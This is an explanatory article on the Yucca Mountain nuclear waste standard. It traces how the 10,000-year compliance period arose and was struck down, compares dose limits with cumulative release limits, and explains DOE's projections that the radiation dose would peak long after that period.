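# Truncated compliance periods: the Yucca Mountain standard and its lesson for AI risk budgets

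## What is a compliance period, and why does its length matter?

A compliance period is the time after a nuclear waste repository is sealed for which its builder must show that the radiation reaching people will stay under a binding limit. A repository is a set of tunnels deep underground for waste that stays dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years. In the United States, the dispute over how long the period should be centered on Yucca Mountain, a ridge in the Nevada desert about 100 miles northwest of Las Vegas, where the Department of Energy (DOE) proposed to bury the country's most radioactive waste. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set the period at 10,000 years in 2001. A federal court threw that out in 2004, and since 2008 the period has been one million years.

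The showing is a forecast, and DOE has to make it before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) will grant a license. EPA's *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, NV* (2001) repeats some reasoning from 1982 about why. Disposal aims to isolate waste for longer than anyone can count on guarding it, so a standard can only affect a repository while people are still developing and operating it. The length of the compliance period determines which forecast harms can keep a repository from getting its license. Harm forecast for later years may still be reported, but it can't block the license.

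### The waste and the mountain

Nuclear fuel consists of ceramic uranium pellets inside metal rods, and it counts as spent when it no longer produces electricity efficiently. The other main form of high-level waste is the residue of reprocessing, which dissolves spent fuel to recover its uranium and plutonium. Most of that residue in the United States comes from government reactors.

NRC's *Backgrounder on Radioactive Waste* explains that some uranium atoms in a reactor split and others capture neutrons. Splitting produces lighter atoms, such as cesium-137 and strontium-90, which give off most of the heat and penetrating radiation. Neutron capture produces heavier elements, such as plutonium, which give off much less of both but decay far more slowly, so they account for most of the remaining hazard after 1,000 years. Ten years after leaving the reactor, a typical fuel assembly still delivers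 more than 10,000 rem an hour at its surface (a rem is 1,000 millirem, the unit used for the Yucca Mountain limits). About 500 rem received at once is fatal, so a person touching the assembly would receive a fatal dose in three minutes.

The waste currently sits in pools of water and in steel-and-concrete casks, mostly at the reactors that produced it. The NRC considers both safe and sees no pressing reason to move fuel from pools to casks faster. But pools and casks need maintenance, while burial is supposed to work without human oversight. In 1995 a National Academy of Sciences committee advising EPA on Yucca Mountain concluded that it would be unreasonable to rely on such oversight to keep even a sealed repository safe. The D.C. Circuit's ruling in *Nuclear Energy Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2004) mentions some of the other options that were not adopted, including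 putting the waste in polar ice caps and sending it to the sun by rocket.

The law caps the Yucca Mountain repository at 70,000 metric tons, and DOE plans to use about 90% of that for spent fuel from commercial power plants. The tunnels would lie about 300 meters below the surface, in layers of hardened volcanic ash, and 300 to 500 meters above the water table. Metal containers would hold the waste, with drip shields over them to keep water off. The containers and shields are engineered barriers, and so is the waste itself, because ceramic fuel and glass dissolve slowly. The rock is the natural barrier. It limits how much water seeps in and delays whatever the water carries out. To count as a barrier under the law, something only has to substantially slow the movement of water or radionuclides (radioactive kinds of atom), or the release of radionuclides from the waste.

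So the designers expect some leakage eventually. In its National Academies Press report, the Academy's committee describes how this would happen in an undisturbed repository. First, a container corrodes through. The more mobile radionuclides escape fairly quickly, and the less soluble ones seep out over a long time. Water carries them down through the unsaturated rock to the aquifer, then sideways to wells and springs, where people drink the water or irrigate crops with it. Some material can also escape upward through the rock as gas.

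### What waiting does to the waste

Radioactive material becomes harmless only by decaying. The half-life of a radionuclide is the time in which half of it decays. The share left after *t* years is (1/2)^(*t*/*h*), where *h* is the half-life in years. The half-lives below come from Argonne National Laboratory's *Summary Radioactive Properties for Selected Radionuclides* (2005), and the last column is calculated from them.

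| Radionuclide | Half-life (years) | Share left after 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Strontium-90 | 29 | practically none |
| Cesium-137 | 30 | practically none |
| Americium-241 | 430 | about one ten-millionth |
| Carbon-14 | 5,700 | 30% |
| Plutonium-239 | 24,000 | 75% |
| Technetium-99 | 210,000 | 97% |
| Neptunium-237 | 2.1 million | 99.7% |
| Iodine-129 | 16 million | 99.96% |

(Sources differ a little on iodine-129. The Academy's committee used 17 million years, and EPA's *Radionuclide Basics* has 15.7 million. Nothing here turns on it.)

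The committee expected most of the original radioactivity to decay to natural background levels while the barriers still held. It also expected some of the longer-lived radionuclides to escape after tens to hundreds of thousands of years or more. Some radionuclides also decay into others that last longer. Americium-241, for example, is nearly gone after 10,000 years, but it decays into neptunium-237.

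### Who decides, and what they measure

The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 split the work among three agencies. EPA sets the standard for protecting the public. The NRC incorporates that standard into its licensing rules and judges whether an applicant meets it. As the applicant, DOE designs, builds and runs the repository, and it alone must show that the repository meets the standard.

Dose is measured as the radiation a person receives, weighted for the sensitivity of different organs. American rules state it in millirem (mrem), and 100 mrem equal 1 millisievert (mSv), the international unit. The legal term for Yucca Mountain is "annual committed effective dose equivalent". "Committed" means that a year's dose also includes the radiation that material swallowed or inhaled that year will later give off inside the body.

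To estimate deaths from radiation doses, EPA assumed that cancer risk rises in a straight line from zero dose. On that assumption, if 100,000 people each received 100 mrem, five or six would die of a cancer caused by the radiation, in addition to the roughly 20,000 who would die of cancer anyway. A dose of 15 mrem over a year would carry a chance of fatal cancer slightly below 1 in 100,000. EPA acknowledged that the straight line was an assumption and cited an analysis that put the true risk anywhere from 1.5 times higher to 4.8 times lower than EPA's estimate. The data also don't exclude a threshold below which radiation does no harm.

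A repository can't be tested for 10,000 years, so the projected dose comes from a performance assessment, a computer simulation of the whole system. The present rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Public Health and Environmental Standards for Disposal*, requires DOE to identify the features, events and processes that might affect the repository, work out their effects, and estimate the resulting yearly dose, weighting each contribution by its probability. DOE may ignore anything with less than one chance in 100 million per year of happening. The NRC then compares the mean of the projected doses with the limit. DOE must vary geology, water and climate in the simulation but keep society, technology and human biology as they are when it applies, so it can't assume a future cure for cancer.

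The simulation calculates the dose to a hypothetical person whom the rule calls the reasonably maximally exposed individual. This person lives above the most contaminated ground water outside a controlled area of up to 300 square kilometers around the site, has the diet and habits of present-day residents of Amargosa Valley, Nevada, and drinks two liters of well water a day. The peak dose is the highest yearly dose this person receives in the simulation, whenever it occurs.

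### Two kinds of limit

A standard can cap either the dose in any one year or the total radioactivity that escapes over the whole compliance period. Ending the period early (truncation) affects these two caps differently.

The first kind is a dose limit. For Yucca Mountain it is 15 mrem a year during the first 10,000 years. Write D(t) for the projected dose in year *t*, L for the limit and T for the length of the compliance period. The repository passes if

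the largest D(t), for *t* between 0 and T, is no more than L.

Only the worst year matters. The second kind, a cumulative release limit, adds the years up. With R(t) for the radioactivity released in year *t*, and C for the cap, the repository passes if

R(1) + R(2) + … + R(T) is no more than C.

EPA's general standard for waste repositories, from which Congress exempted Yucca Mountain, contains a limit of this sort. For each 1,000 metric tons of heavy metal (mostly uranium) in the fuel, the table in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) permits a release over 10,000 years of 100 curies (a unit of radioactivity) of iodine-129, or 10,000 curies of technetium-99. Because the releases are forecasts, the Code's *Containment requirements* limit the probability of exceeding the permitted total. The chance of exceeding it must be below 1 in 10, and the chance of exceeding ten times that total must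 be below 1 in 1,000.

A release limit makes licensing simpler because the applicant has less work to do tracing radionuclides to the people they might reach. But it also obscures how much harm the releases would do. *Yucca Mountain Standards*, the summary of the committee's report, advises against adopting such a limit.

If the compliance period is cut short at year T, a dose limit still fully protects people who live before T but gives no protection to those who live after it. When the peak dose comes after T, the test includes at most the rise toward it. Once the period includes the peak, extending it doesn't change the result, because the worst year has already been tested. The natural place to end the compliance period for a dose limit is therefore somewhere past the peak.

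A cumulative limit has no such place while anything is still leaking. Every further year adds to the total, so a cap of 100 curies over 20,000 years is stricter than the same cap over 10,000, and the number means little without its period. Truncating the period leaves part of the total uncounted. Suppose, with invented figures and ignoring probabilities, that a repository holding 1,000 metric tons leaks 0.015 curies of iodine-129 a year from year 5,000 to year 15,000. It releases 150 curies in all, but only 75 by year 10,000, so it passes a 10,000-year test with a cap of 100. A dose limit would handle this leak better. If the steady leak gives the person at the well too high a dose in year 14,000, it also does so in year 6,000, and the repository fails the 10,000-year test. But a truncated dose limit misses doses that arrive only after the period ends.

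### An invented example: the longer-lived container

Apart from the 15 mrem limit, the numbers in this example are made up.

In one design, the containers corrode early and the projected dose peaks at 60 mrem a year in year 5,000. That is four times the limit, so the design fails. The engineers then specify a container that lasts 10,000 years longer. The waste, the rock and the well stay the same, so the whole dose curve shifts 10,000 years later, and the 60 mrem peak falls in year 15,000. The design now passes a 10,000-year test because the simulation shows no dose before year 10,000.

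The person at the well in year 15,000 receives exactly what the person in year 5,000 would have received. A 15 mrem limit that applied at the peak would have failed both designs. (The standard of 2008 would pass the second one too, for a different reason: after year 10,000 it raises the limit to 100 mrem.)

Whether the dose stays the same after the 10,000-year delay depends on which radionuclides it comes from, as the last column of the table above shows. If all 60 mrem came from americium-241, the better container would reduce the dose to less than a hundred-thousandth of a millirem. If it all came from plutonium-239, 45 mrem would remain, still three times the limit. With technetium-99, 58 mrem would remain, and with iodine-129 or neptunium-237 the change would be too small to notice.

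Delay gives the shorter-lived radionuclides time to decay, but most of that decay happens early. If a container holds for 1,000 years, the cesium-137 inside goes through 33 half-lives, and only about one part in ten billion remains. Much less decay happens over the next 9,000 years. A dose that arrives after year 10,000 will tend to come from radionuclides that decay very little in another 10,000 years. The committee gave technetium-99 as an example of a radionuclide likely to take more than 10,000 years to reach people from Yucca Mountain.

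The real design changed in the same direction as the invented one. EPA's *Public-Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2001), an assessment of what the rule would cost, describes the change. Around 1988 DOE planned small, thin-walled canisters and expected the rock to provide most of the containment, with ground water taking tens of thousands of years to travel through it. By 2001 the safety case relied mainly on large, multi-walled containers and drip shields, and DOE projected no releases for more than 10,000 years if nothing worse than gradual wear occurred. EPA denied that its standards had caused the change, and credited what DOE had learned about the site, advice from outside reviewers and a wish to reduce uncertainty. That may well be right, though the document was meant to show that the rule would cost DOE nothing, and the denial served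 that purpose. Even if nobody games the rule, engineers who just want a better container will also push the dose past year 10,000.

### Dates of the dispute

The D.C. Circuit ruling and EPA's web summary of the rule, *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada*, together give the main dates.

- 1985: EPA issues its general standard for waste repositories.
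- 1992: Congress orders a separate standard for Yucca Mountain.
- 1995: The National Academy of Sciences reports.
- 2001: EPA issues the Yucca Mountain standard, with a compliance period of 10,000 years.
- 2004: The court strikes down the 10,000-year period.
- 2008: EPA extends the standard to one million years.

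## Where did the 10,000-year limit come from?

EPA proposed the 10,000-year period in December 1982, two months before DOE named nine possible repository sites: Yucca Mountain, one in solidified lava in Washington State, and seven in salt in Texas, Utah, Louisiana and Mississippi. The Nuclear Waste Policy Act called for a single standard that would apply to any of them. EPA missed the Act's deadline of January 1984 and finished only after environmental groups sued, according to *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1987), a decision of the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston. EPA published the standard in September 1985 as Part 191 of Title 40 of the Code of Federal Regulations (40 CFR Part 191).

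The rule's main protection against leaks after burial is its containment requirement, which limits cumulative releases. The limit applies only to radioactive material that reaches the "accessible environment", which includes the air, the land surface, rivers, lakes and oceans, and all rock and ground water outside a controlled area around the waste. The controlled area can cover up to 100 square kilometers and extend up to 5 kilometers from the waste. EPA excluded releases inside this area because it treated the surrounding rock as part of the container.

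### From 1,000 deaths to a table of curies

EPA worked backward from the goal that a repository holding the waste from 100,000 metric tons of reactor fuel should cause no more than 1,000 premature cancer deaths in its first 10,000 years, an average of one every ten years. The goal allows 10 deaths for each 1,000 metric tons, the unit used in the release table.

The next step was to convert deaths into curies. For each radionuclide, EPA used general models of how radioactivity moves through water, soil and food to estimate how many deaths one curie would cause after it escaped. The permitted release then follows from a division:

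release limit = 10 deaths ÷ deaths per curie.

EPA rounded the results to powers of ten, so reversing the division gives only the approximate number of deaths it attributed to each curie of a radionuclide. The limit of 100 curies for iodine-129 implies one death for every 10 curies released. The limit for technetium-99 is 10,000 curies, which implies one death for every 1,000 curies.

A real repository would leak several radionuclides at once, so each uses up a share of the same allowance. If Q is the projected release of a radionuclide and L is its limit, the repository stays within the cap if

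Q₁/L₁ + Q₂/L₂ + Q₃/L₃ + … is no more than 1.

For example, 50 curies of iodine-129 and 5,000 curies of technetium-99 would each use half of the allowance for 1,000 metric tons. By EPA's models, each release would cause five deaths. Under the probability limits, a repository for 100,000 metric tons must have less than a 1 in 10 chance of releasing enough to cause 1,000 deaths, and less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of releasing enough to cause 10,000.

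The 1,000 deaths include only those caused by material that escapes in the first 10,000 years, not all the deaths the waste might cause.

EPA defended the size of the allowance by comparing the waste with the uranium ore used to produce it. The rule's summary in the Federal Register says the risk to future generations would be no greater than if the ore had stayed in the ground. The fuller explanation, which the First Circuit quoted, makes a slightly weaker claim. Estimates of the risk from unmined ore covered a range, and EPA claimed only that the risk from the waste would be at or below the middle of that range. If the true risk from ore is in the lower half, a repository that used its whole allowance would be riskier than the ore.

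The comparison with unmined ore helps explain why EPA settled on 1,000 deaths rather than 10,000, but not why the count should stop at year 10,000, since the ore stays radioactive for far longer.

### EPA's reasons for stopping there

EPA argued that a period shorter than 10,000 years would make the long-term risk look deceptively low. It wanted a period long enough to distinguish sites that isolate waste well from sites that isolate it badly. It argued against a longer period because it expected major geological changes after 10,000 years that nobody could predict.

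To illustrate the first argument with invented figures, suppose ground water takes 2,000 years to carry waste out of one site and 8,000 years to carry it out of another. A 1,000-year test would project no releases from either site, while a 10,000-year test would show that the second is better. But if the travel times were 20,000 and 80,000 years, the 10,000-year test would also show no difference. Wanting to tell good sites from bad is therefore a reason to test over at least 10,000 years, and over a longer period if the ground water is slow enough.

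So the upper end of the period rests on the second argument, about geology. In 1983 a subcommittee of EPA's Science Advisory Board, an independent panel, reviewed the proposal and supported the 10,000-year figure. It judged that forecasts could extend that far "with reasonable confidence", and that the period would probably be free of new volcanoes and ice ages. It also recommended considering releases "somewhat beyond 10,000 years" when choosing a site. EPA worked with DOE and the NRC on that recommendation, and DOE's siting rules eventually required DOE to compare the candidate sites' releases over 100,000 years.

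The rules relied on the models for 100,000 years when choosing a site but for only 10,000 when licensing one. There is a case for this difference, because a comparison needs less accuracy. If the models overstate every site's releases by a factor of five, the ranking is still right, but a license that depends on a fixed cap may be wrongly refused. Even so, the people who wrote these rules evidently thought calculations past year 10,000 were informative enough to help rank sites, though they left them out of the test that could stop a repository.

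EPA also believed that a repository able to meet the limits for 10,000 years would keep protecting people well beyond that. This was more reasonable in 1985 than it later became. The NRC's rules at the time required containers to last 300 to 1,000 years and limited later releases from the engineered barriers to one part in 100,000 a year. With a container at the long end of that range, a 10,000-year test would include 9,000 years in which waste could leak into the rock, up to 9% of it. Good results over those years would be some evidence of how the rock would perform later. They are much weaker evidence if the containers are expected to last the whole 10,000 years, as DOE projected for Yucca Mountain by 2001, because the rock then has almost nothing to hold back until the test is over.

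### A shorter period for the people nearby

The 1982 proposal did not limit the dose to any one person. EPA had considered such a limit but decided that a cap on total releases would protect the population and make licensing easier. Public comments changed its mind. A repository gathers a lot of radioactivity in one place, and ground water dilutes it very little. Total deaths could therefore stay low while someone with a well near the site received, by EPA's estimate, several thousand millirem a year or more.

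The final rule added a dose limit of 25 millirem a year to the whole body, or 75 to any one organ. To apply it, DOE had to assume that people drank two liters a day from any major source of ground water outside the controlled area. The rule also limited contamination of a few especially valuable sources of drinking water at or near the site. Both protections ended after 1,000 years.

EPA had two main arguments for the shorter period. The first was that 1,000 years was already long enough to force builders to use good engineered barriers at sites where ground water flows. The second was that doses are harder to forecast than total releases. To calculate total releases, DOE has to estimate how much radioactivity crosses the edge of the controlled area. To calculate a dose, it also has to estimate the concentration in every stream of ground water that someone might drill into, in every direction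 and down to 2,500 feet. EPA thought that at some sites the only sure way to meet a 10,000-year dose limit would be very expensive barriers that leaked nothing for most of that time. These would help individuals but do little for the population as a whole.

Because of that difference in difficulty, how far ahead a repository can be predicted depends on what the forecast is for. But a 1,000-year dose limit was badly matched to the danger that had led EPA to add it. EPA expected waste to reach nearby ground water "several hundreds or thousands of years after disposal", so the limit could expire at about the time people began to need it.

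### What the court sent back, and what it kept

The Natural Resources Defense Council, two other environmental groups, and the states of Maine, Vermont, Minnesota and Texas challenged the rule. Texas had one of the three sites that DOE had by then picked for detailed study; the others were Yucca Mountain and Hanford, in Washington State. In 1987 the court found three faults in the rule.

The dose limit allowed more contamination of drinking water than EPA's own rules under the Safe Drinking Water Act, and EPA hadn't explained why. The court accepted that Congress had in effect agreed to let ground water inside the controlled area be contaminated, since a repository uses the rock there as a barrier. But it found no excuse for EPA's failure to explain the conflict outside that area. The judges wrote that either the drinking water standard was much too strict or the waste standard was inadequate.

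The second fault was the 1,000-year period for individual doses. EPA had defended it by pointing out that a longer period would do little for the population. But the limit existed to protect individuals whom the population-wide cap might miss, and the judges found no evidence that EPA had weighed how a longer period would benefit them. EPA's own analysis had found that some salt sites looked able to protect individuals for 10,000 years without any engineered barriers, and that copper canisters could do the same even at a basalt site.

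The judges were also troubled that the new limit seemed to change nothing. EPA expected every site under study to meet it "without additional precautions beyond those planned". That doesn't prove the limit was too weak, because DOE might already have been planning to do enough. But if DOE would have done the same engineering anyway, EPA couldn't credibly claim that 1,000 years was long enough to force good engineering.

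The third fault was that EPA had added the special ground water protections without giving the public a chance to comment. The protections depended on a category of water, "Class I", that EPA didn't define until August 1984, after the comment period had closed.

Minnesota also challenged the 10,000-year period for cumulative releases, arguing that it had no technical or scientific basis, but here EPA won. The judges accepted the agency's argument that a shorter period would understate the risk and a longer one would involve unpredictable geology, and they noted the Science Advisory Board's support. They also cited a Supreme Court decision that judges should be at their most deferential when an agency makes scientific judgments "at the frontiers of science". For similar reasons they let EPA require only a "reasonable expectation" that a repository would meet the limits, since nobody can prove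 what will happen over thousands of years.

The court deferred to EPA on the 10,000-year limit for cumulative releases because the agency had a rational explanation for it, without deciding that 10,000 was the best number. The judges also left open a 1,000-year dose limit, saying expressly that it might be defensible if EPA explained it better.

The victory had little immediate effect, because the court threw out all the disposal standards, including the part it had just upheld. Only the limits for storing and handling waste before burial stayed in force.

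### The 1993 revision

Congress intervened before EPA had repaired the rule. According to the National Academies' 1995 report on Yucca Mountain, Congress told DOE in 1987 to study only that site, and in 1992 it exempted the site from Part 191. A separate 1992 law, the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant Land Withdrawal Act, restored the parts of the disposal standards that the First Circuit hadn't faulted. This brought back the 10,000-year containment requirement with its table of curie limits unchanged.

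In December 1993 EPA issued new versions of the dose limit and the ground water rules. It lengthened the period for both from 1,000 to 10,000 years, though it could have kept 1,000 years and written a better defense. It also cut the dose limit to 15 millirem a year and tied the ground water limits to the drinking water standards.

All three tests now ended at 10,000 years, which was tidier and gave individuals 9,000 more years of protection. The change also applied a figure from a cumulative limit to a dose limit. The First Circuit had accepted EPA's reasons for the figure as they applied to total releases. It did not have to consider whether 10,000 years was a sensible cutoff for a dose limit, which depends on whether the year with the highest dose comes before the cutoff.

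The Yucca Mountain standard of 2001 used the same 15 millirem limit and 10,000-year period. In its cost assessment for that standard, EPA described the main components of its standards as "essentially unchanged" since 1985. That is hard to accept for the dose limit, which now applied for ten times as long. The D.C. Circuit struck down the Yucca Mountain period in 2004 under the separate 1992 law for that site, which was passed after the First Circuit ruled.

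### The repository still judged by this rule

After Yucca Mountain was removed from Part 191, the disposal standards still applied to the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP), a DOE repository in a salt bed near Carlsbad, New Mexico. WIPP takes transuranic waste from the nuclear weapons program. This waste contains alpha-emitting elements heavier than uranium, with half-lives of more than 20 years, at concentrations above one ten-millionth of a curie per gram. Because it isn't spent fuel, its release limits are scaled to its radioactivity rather than to tons of fuel, with each million curies of these elements counting as 1,000 metric tons of fuel.

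EPA, rather than the NRC, decides whether WIPP complies. It first certified the plant in 1998, and the first waste arrived in 1999. The Land Withdrawal Act requires DOE to show every five years that the plant still meets the disposal standards, until decommissioning is complete. Each time, DOE updates its performance assessment with what it has learned about the site and the waste, and EPA reviews the result. EPA recertified the plant in 2006, 2010, 2017 and 2022.

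These reviews let EPA catch a mistaken forecast while people are still working at the site and can do something about it. The compliance period still ends 10,000 years after disposal, however many reviews EPA conducts.

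## When would the radiation dose from Yucca Mountain peak?

DOE calculated that the dose would peak between 10,000 and a million years after the repository closes. In one set of calculations, prepared for the National Academy of Sciences committee, the peak came around year 100,000 under the baseline assumptions and around year 630,000 when the analysts assumed that one element, neptunium, dissolves more easily.

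Duguid, Andrews and Brandstetter reported these results for DOE in *Calculations Supporting Evaluation of Potential Environmental Standards for Yucca Mountain* (1994). They deliberately kept the model simple, left out volcanoes and earthquakes, and warned against reading the results as predictions. Three computer programs gave peaks of similar size at similar dates, which is some reassurance about the arithmetic. But the runs shared the same basic assumptions about the site, so they could all be wrong in the same way.

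### From rain to a farm well

The release starts with rain that soaks in below the plant roots and moves down through the rock. The 1994 baseline assumed 1 millimeter of water a year. Much of this water would probably bypass the waste, because suction in the rock's fine pores tends to keep it from dripping into an open tunnel. In DOE's later design, drip shields deflect any water that does drip.

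Next, corrosion has to open the containers. In the later design, they have an outer layer of Alloy 22, a corrosion-resistant metal. A few might still fail early because of bad heat treatment during manufacture. DOE considered this possibility in *Environmental Consequences of Long-Term Repository Performance*, an appendix to its 2002 environmental impact statement. In the 1994 baseline, all 30,000 containers failed at the start, and water reached all the fuel inside them.

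Iodine-129, technetium-99 and carbon-14 dissolve so readily that they escape as fast as the fuel breaks down. The analysts estimate that one part in 10,000 of the fuel breaks down each year. At that rate, about 5.6 kilograms of technetium would leave the containers each year, and the supply would last 10,000 years.

Neptunium-237 leaves far more slowly, because very little of it dissolves in water. The baseline assumed that a cubic meter of water could hold a thousandth of a gram. The 94 cubic meters flowing through the containers each year would therefore dissolve about a tenth of a gram, out of more than 40 metric tons. Dissolving it all would take about 460 million years, so nearly all of it would decay in place.

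The water then sinks 200 meters to the water table. In this model, water occupies a tenth of the rock's volume, so 1 millimeter of new water a year pushes the column down by 10 millimeters, and the descent takes 20,000 years. The analysts added 5,000 years for 5 kilometers of travel through the aquifer, bringing the total from the waste to the well to 25,000 years.

The well later moved, because EPA's 2001 standard required DOE to calculate the dose about 18 kilometers south of the repository, in the direction the ground water flows. Nobody lives 5 kilometers away, where the water lies more than 360 meters down in hard volcanic rock. When EPA wrote the standard, eight people lived about 20 kilometers away, and the nearest farm was about 23 kilometers away. The closest population center was 30 kilometers away, where the water lies only 9 to 40 meters down.

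EPA argued that moving the well farther from the mountain would raise the dose. A person living near the mountain might drink contaminated water but wouldn't grow food with it, because pumping irrigation water from such a great depth costs too much. A person at 18 kilometers would do both. The extra distance also dilutes the waste very little, because the ground water travels most of the way through narrow fractures, where it doesn't mix much. DOE assumed that the wells at 18 kilometers would draw up all the radioactive material that reached them.

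Few people would be exposed this way. Duguid and colleagues estimated that the ground water near the site could support between 14 and 150 people if they used it for all their food, drinking and household needs.

### Which radionuclides arrive first

Iodine travels at the speed of the water. Most other elements stick to minerals along the way and fall behind. The 1994 model expresses this as a factor by which the rock slows each element, so

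arrival time ≈ travel time of the water × slowing factor.

The third column below applies that rule to the baseline's 25,000 years. The fourth gives the date of the peak in the full calculation.

| Radionuclide | Slowing factor | Rule of thumb (years) | Peak in the model (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iodine-129 | 1 | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Technetium-99 | 5 | 125,000 | 100,000 |
| Neptunium-237 | 16 | 400,000 | 630,000 |
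| Plutonium-239 | 1,820 | 45 million | decays on the way |

The rule gets the order right and the dates roughly right. Neptunium probably peaks later than the rule suggests because it keeps dissolving for so long. Carbon-14 also moves at the speed of the water, but most of it would escape upward from the mountain as a gas.

So iodine dominates the early dose, technetium follows, and neptunium dominates the late dose. In the model, plutonium-239 decays before it arrives, because the trip takes 45 million years, nearly 1,900 of its half-lives. Later work gives more reason for concern about plutonium, because it can attach to colloids, particles small enough to drift with the water. DOE's *Yucca Mountain Repository SAR*, the safety analysis report in its 2008 license application, traces plutonium-242 by this route. That isotope has a half-life of about 380,000 years, so it can survive a long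 trip.

### What a better container does to the peak

The analysts also reran the model with containers that lasted 10,000 and 100,000 years, and with faster groundwater. Each figure is the peak dose from one radionuclide, in mrem a year, followed by the date of that peak.

| Case | Iodine-129 | Technetium-99 |
|---|---|---|
| Containers fail at the start | 170 in year 25,000 | 400 in year 100,000 |
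| Containers last 10,000 years | 170 in year 35,000 | 390 in year 110,000 |
| Containers last 100,000 years | 170 in year 130,000 | 290 in year 200,000 |
| Containers fail at the start, water takes 10,000 years | 320 in year 16,000 | 1,800 in year 50,000 |

These figures come from single runs with fixed inputs, so they are not means or medians. They are also rough, since the study's text gives an overall baseline peak of about 100 mrem, while its table gives 400 mrem for technetium alone.

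A container that lasts 10,000 years delays the peak dose but barely changes its size. Even one that lasts 100,000 years leaves the iodine dose unchanged and cuts the technetium dose by only about a quarter. DOE's figures follow the same pattern as the invented example with the longer-lived container.

Slower water lowers the peaks much more. When the travel time rises from 10,000 to 100,000 years, the technetium peak falls by a factor of 220 and the iodine peak by a factor of 15, because less water flows through the waste and the radionuclides have more time to decay on the way.

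Better containers could lower the peak a lot if they spread the failures over time, but these runs exclude that possibility because all the containers fail at the same moment. If they instead failed evenly over a million years, each would still release its iodine over about 10,000 years, but only around one in a hundred would be releasing any at a given time, so the yearly release would fall to roughly a hundredth. The spread of failure dates can therefore matter more than the average lifetime, and a design that only postpones a simultaneous failure lowers the peak very little.

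### How uncertain is the size of the peak?

Neptunium is the biggest unknown in the 1994 results. In the baseline, its dose peaks at only about 15 mrem a year, well below technetium's. But DOE's fuller 1993 assessment used solubilities up to 100,000 times higher. Multiplying the baseline solubility by 100 raises the neptunium peak to 1,200 mrem, which makes it the largest dose and moves the overall peak from year 100,000 to year 630,000. At 100,000 times the baseline, the dose reaches 22,000 mrem in year 320,000. The dose stops rising in proportion to solubility because all the neptunium dissolves in about 4,000 years.

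The date of the overall peak therefore depends on a property that chemists can measure in a laboratory, so Duguid and colleagues recommended more work on it.

Dilution in the aquifer matters nearly as much. The model mixes the waste through 2,400 meters of water-bearing rock, a figure taken from EPA's calculations. If the waste mixes through only 1,000 meters, every dose is 2.4 times higher, and at 100 meters it is 25 times higher. Other assumptions raise the estimated doses. For example, the model ignores the metal cladding around the fuel and exposes all the fuel in a container as soon as the container fails. The analysts called their results conservative, meaning likely to be too high, mostly because of assumptions like these. I would not rely on that label, because less dilution could make the doses 25 times higher.

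For comparison, the analysts also calculated the dose people would receive from drinking water near natural uranium deposits equivalent to the repository. It was 30 mrem a year for one kind of deposit and 400 for another. Over 10,000 years the deposits would cause between 2,000 and 17,000 health effects, against the 1,000 deaths on which EPA had based its general standard. The analysts concluded that a new dose limit could reasonably be 100 mrem a year or higher. They were working for the agency that would have to meet the limit, but a peak of a few hundred millirem does fall within the range they calculated for natural ore.

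### The projections for recommending the site

By 2001 DOE had a fuller performance assessment, which it used in deciding whether to recommend the site. DOE expected no leaks from gradual wear in the first 10,000 years. EPA explained that the entire dose DOE projected for that period therefore came from the possibility that molten rock would rise into the repository.

DOE put the chance of that at 1.6 in 100 million per year. This is barely above 1 in 100 million, the cutoff below which DOE may ignore an event. EPA pointed out that a slightly lower estimate would have removed volcanoes from the assessment. The chance adds up to about 1 in 6,000 over 10,000 years and about 1.6% over a million years.

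Molten rock could erupt through the repository and throw waste into the air, or it could intrude underground and break containers, letting ground water carry their contents away. The 2002 impact statement used a 77% probability that a volcanic event at the repository would include an eruption through it. DOE also assumed that the wind would always blow toward the exposed person. EPA thought this whole treatment of volcanic risk was extremely conservative.

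The mean dose from a volcano reflects a small chance of a large dose, whereas DOE expects the dose from corroded containers to occur. If an event with a 1 in 6,000 chance of happening gave someone 600 mrem in a year, it would add only 0.1 mrem to the mean, because almost certainly nobody would receive anything.

That later dose was much larger. NIRS, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, reported that the same DOE assessment gave a mean dose of about 600 mrem a year and a median of about 200 at the time of the peak, after the containers had failed. The group rounded these figures and cited them while arguing against a proposed limit.

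The gap between the mean of 600 mrem and the median of 200 mrem comes from a few simulations with very high doses. Five runs that gave 10, 50, 200, 240 and 2,500 mrem would have exactly that mean and median. The worst run accounts for most of the mean, but the median would be the same however high that run's dose was. Under a limit of 300 mrem, for example, this repository would fail if judged by the mean and pass if judged by the median.

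### What changed by 2008

In its license application, DOE modeled more ways for the repository to go wrong. It ran separate cases for containers and drip shields that fail early, earthquake shaking, movement along a fault, an intrusion of molten rock, and an eruption. For each case, it calculated doses over both 10,000 and a million years.

In the 2002 impact statement, DOE assumed that about 30,000 years would pass before a driller looking for water or minerals could hit the waste without noticing, because corrosion must first weaken the metal enough. In the application, it raised that figure to 200,000 years. The change suggests that DOE had come to expect the metal barriers to last far longer. By the logic of the 1994 runs, longer-lasting barriers would mostly postpone the peak, and would lower it only to the extent that the containers also failed at more scattered dates.

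Later estimates of water flow were higher, and so less favorable. NRC's *Implementation of a Dose Standard After 10,000 Years* (2009) requires DOE to assume that between 10 and 100 millimeters of water a year, with an average of 37, percolate down to the repository after year 10,000, to allow for a wetter climate. The highest value that Duguid and colleagues tried was 4 millimeters a year. In their simple model, 37 millimeters a year would carry water from the repository to the water table in about 540 years, compared with 20,000 in their baseline. The 540-year figure is only illustrative, because real water moves through both pores and fractures. But if it is even roughly right, the rock above the water table would do little to delay iodine, and the date of the iodine dose would depend mainly on when the drip shields and containers fail.

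Earthquakes matter for the same reason, because they can damage the metal and the tunnels. They are unlikely to flood the repository. A 1992 National Research Council study, cited by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, found that an earthquake could raise the water table by a few tens of meters at most, and the tunnels would lie hundreds of meters above it. The National Academies' *Assessing Compliance* noted that a projection of the maximum risk can handle earthquakes as long as that risk depends mainly on whether one happens rather than when.

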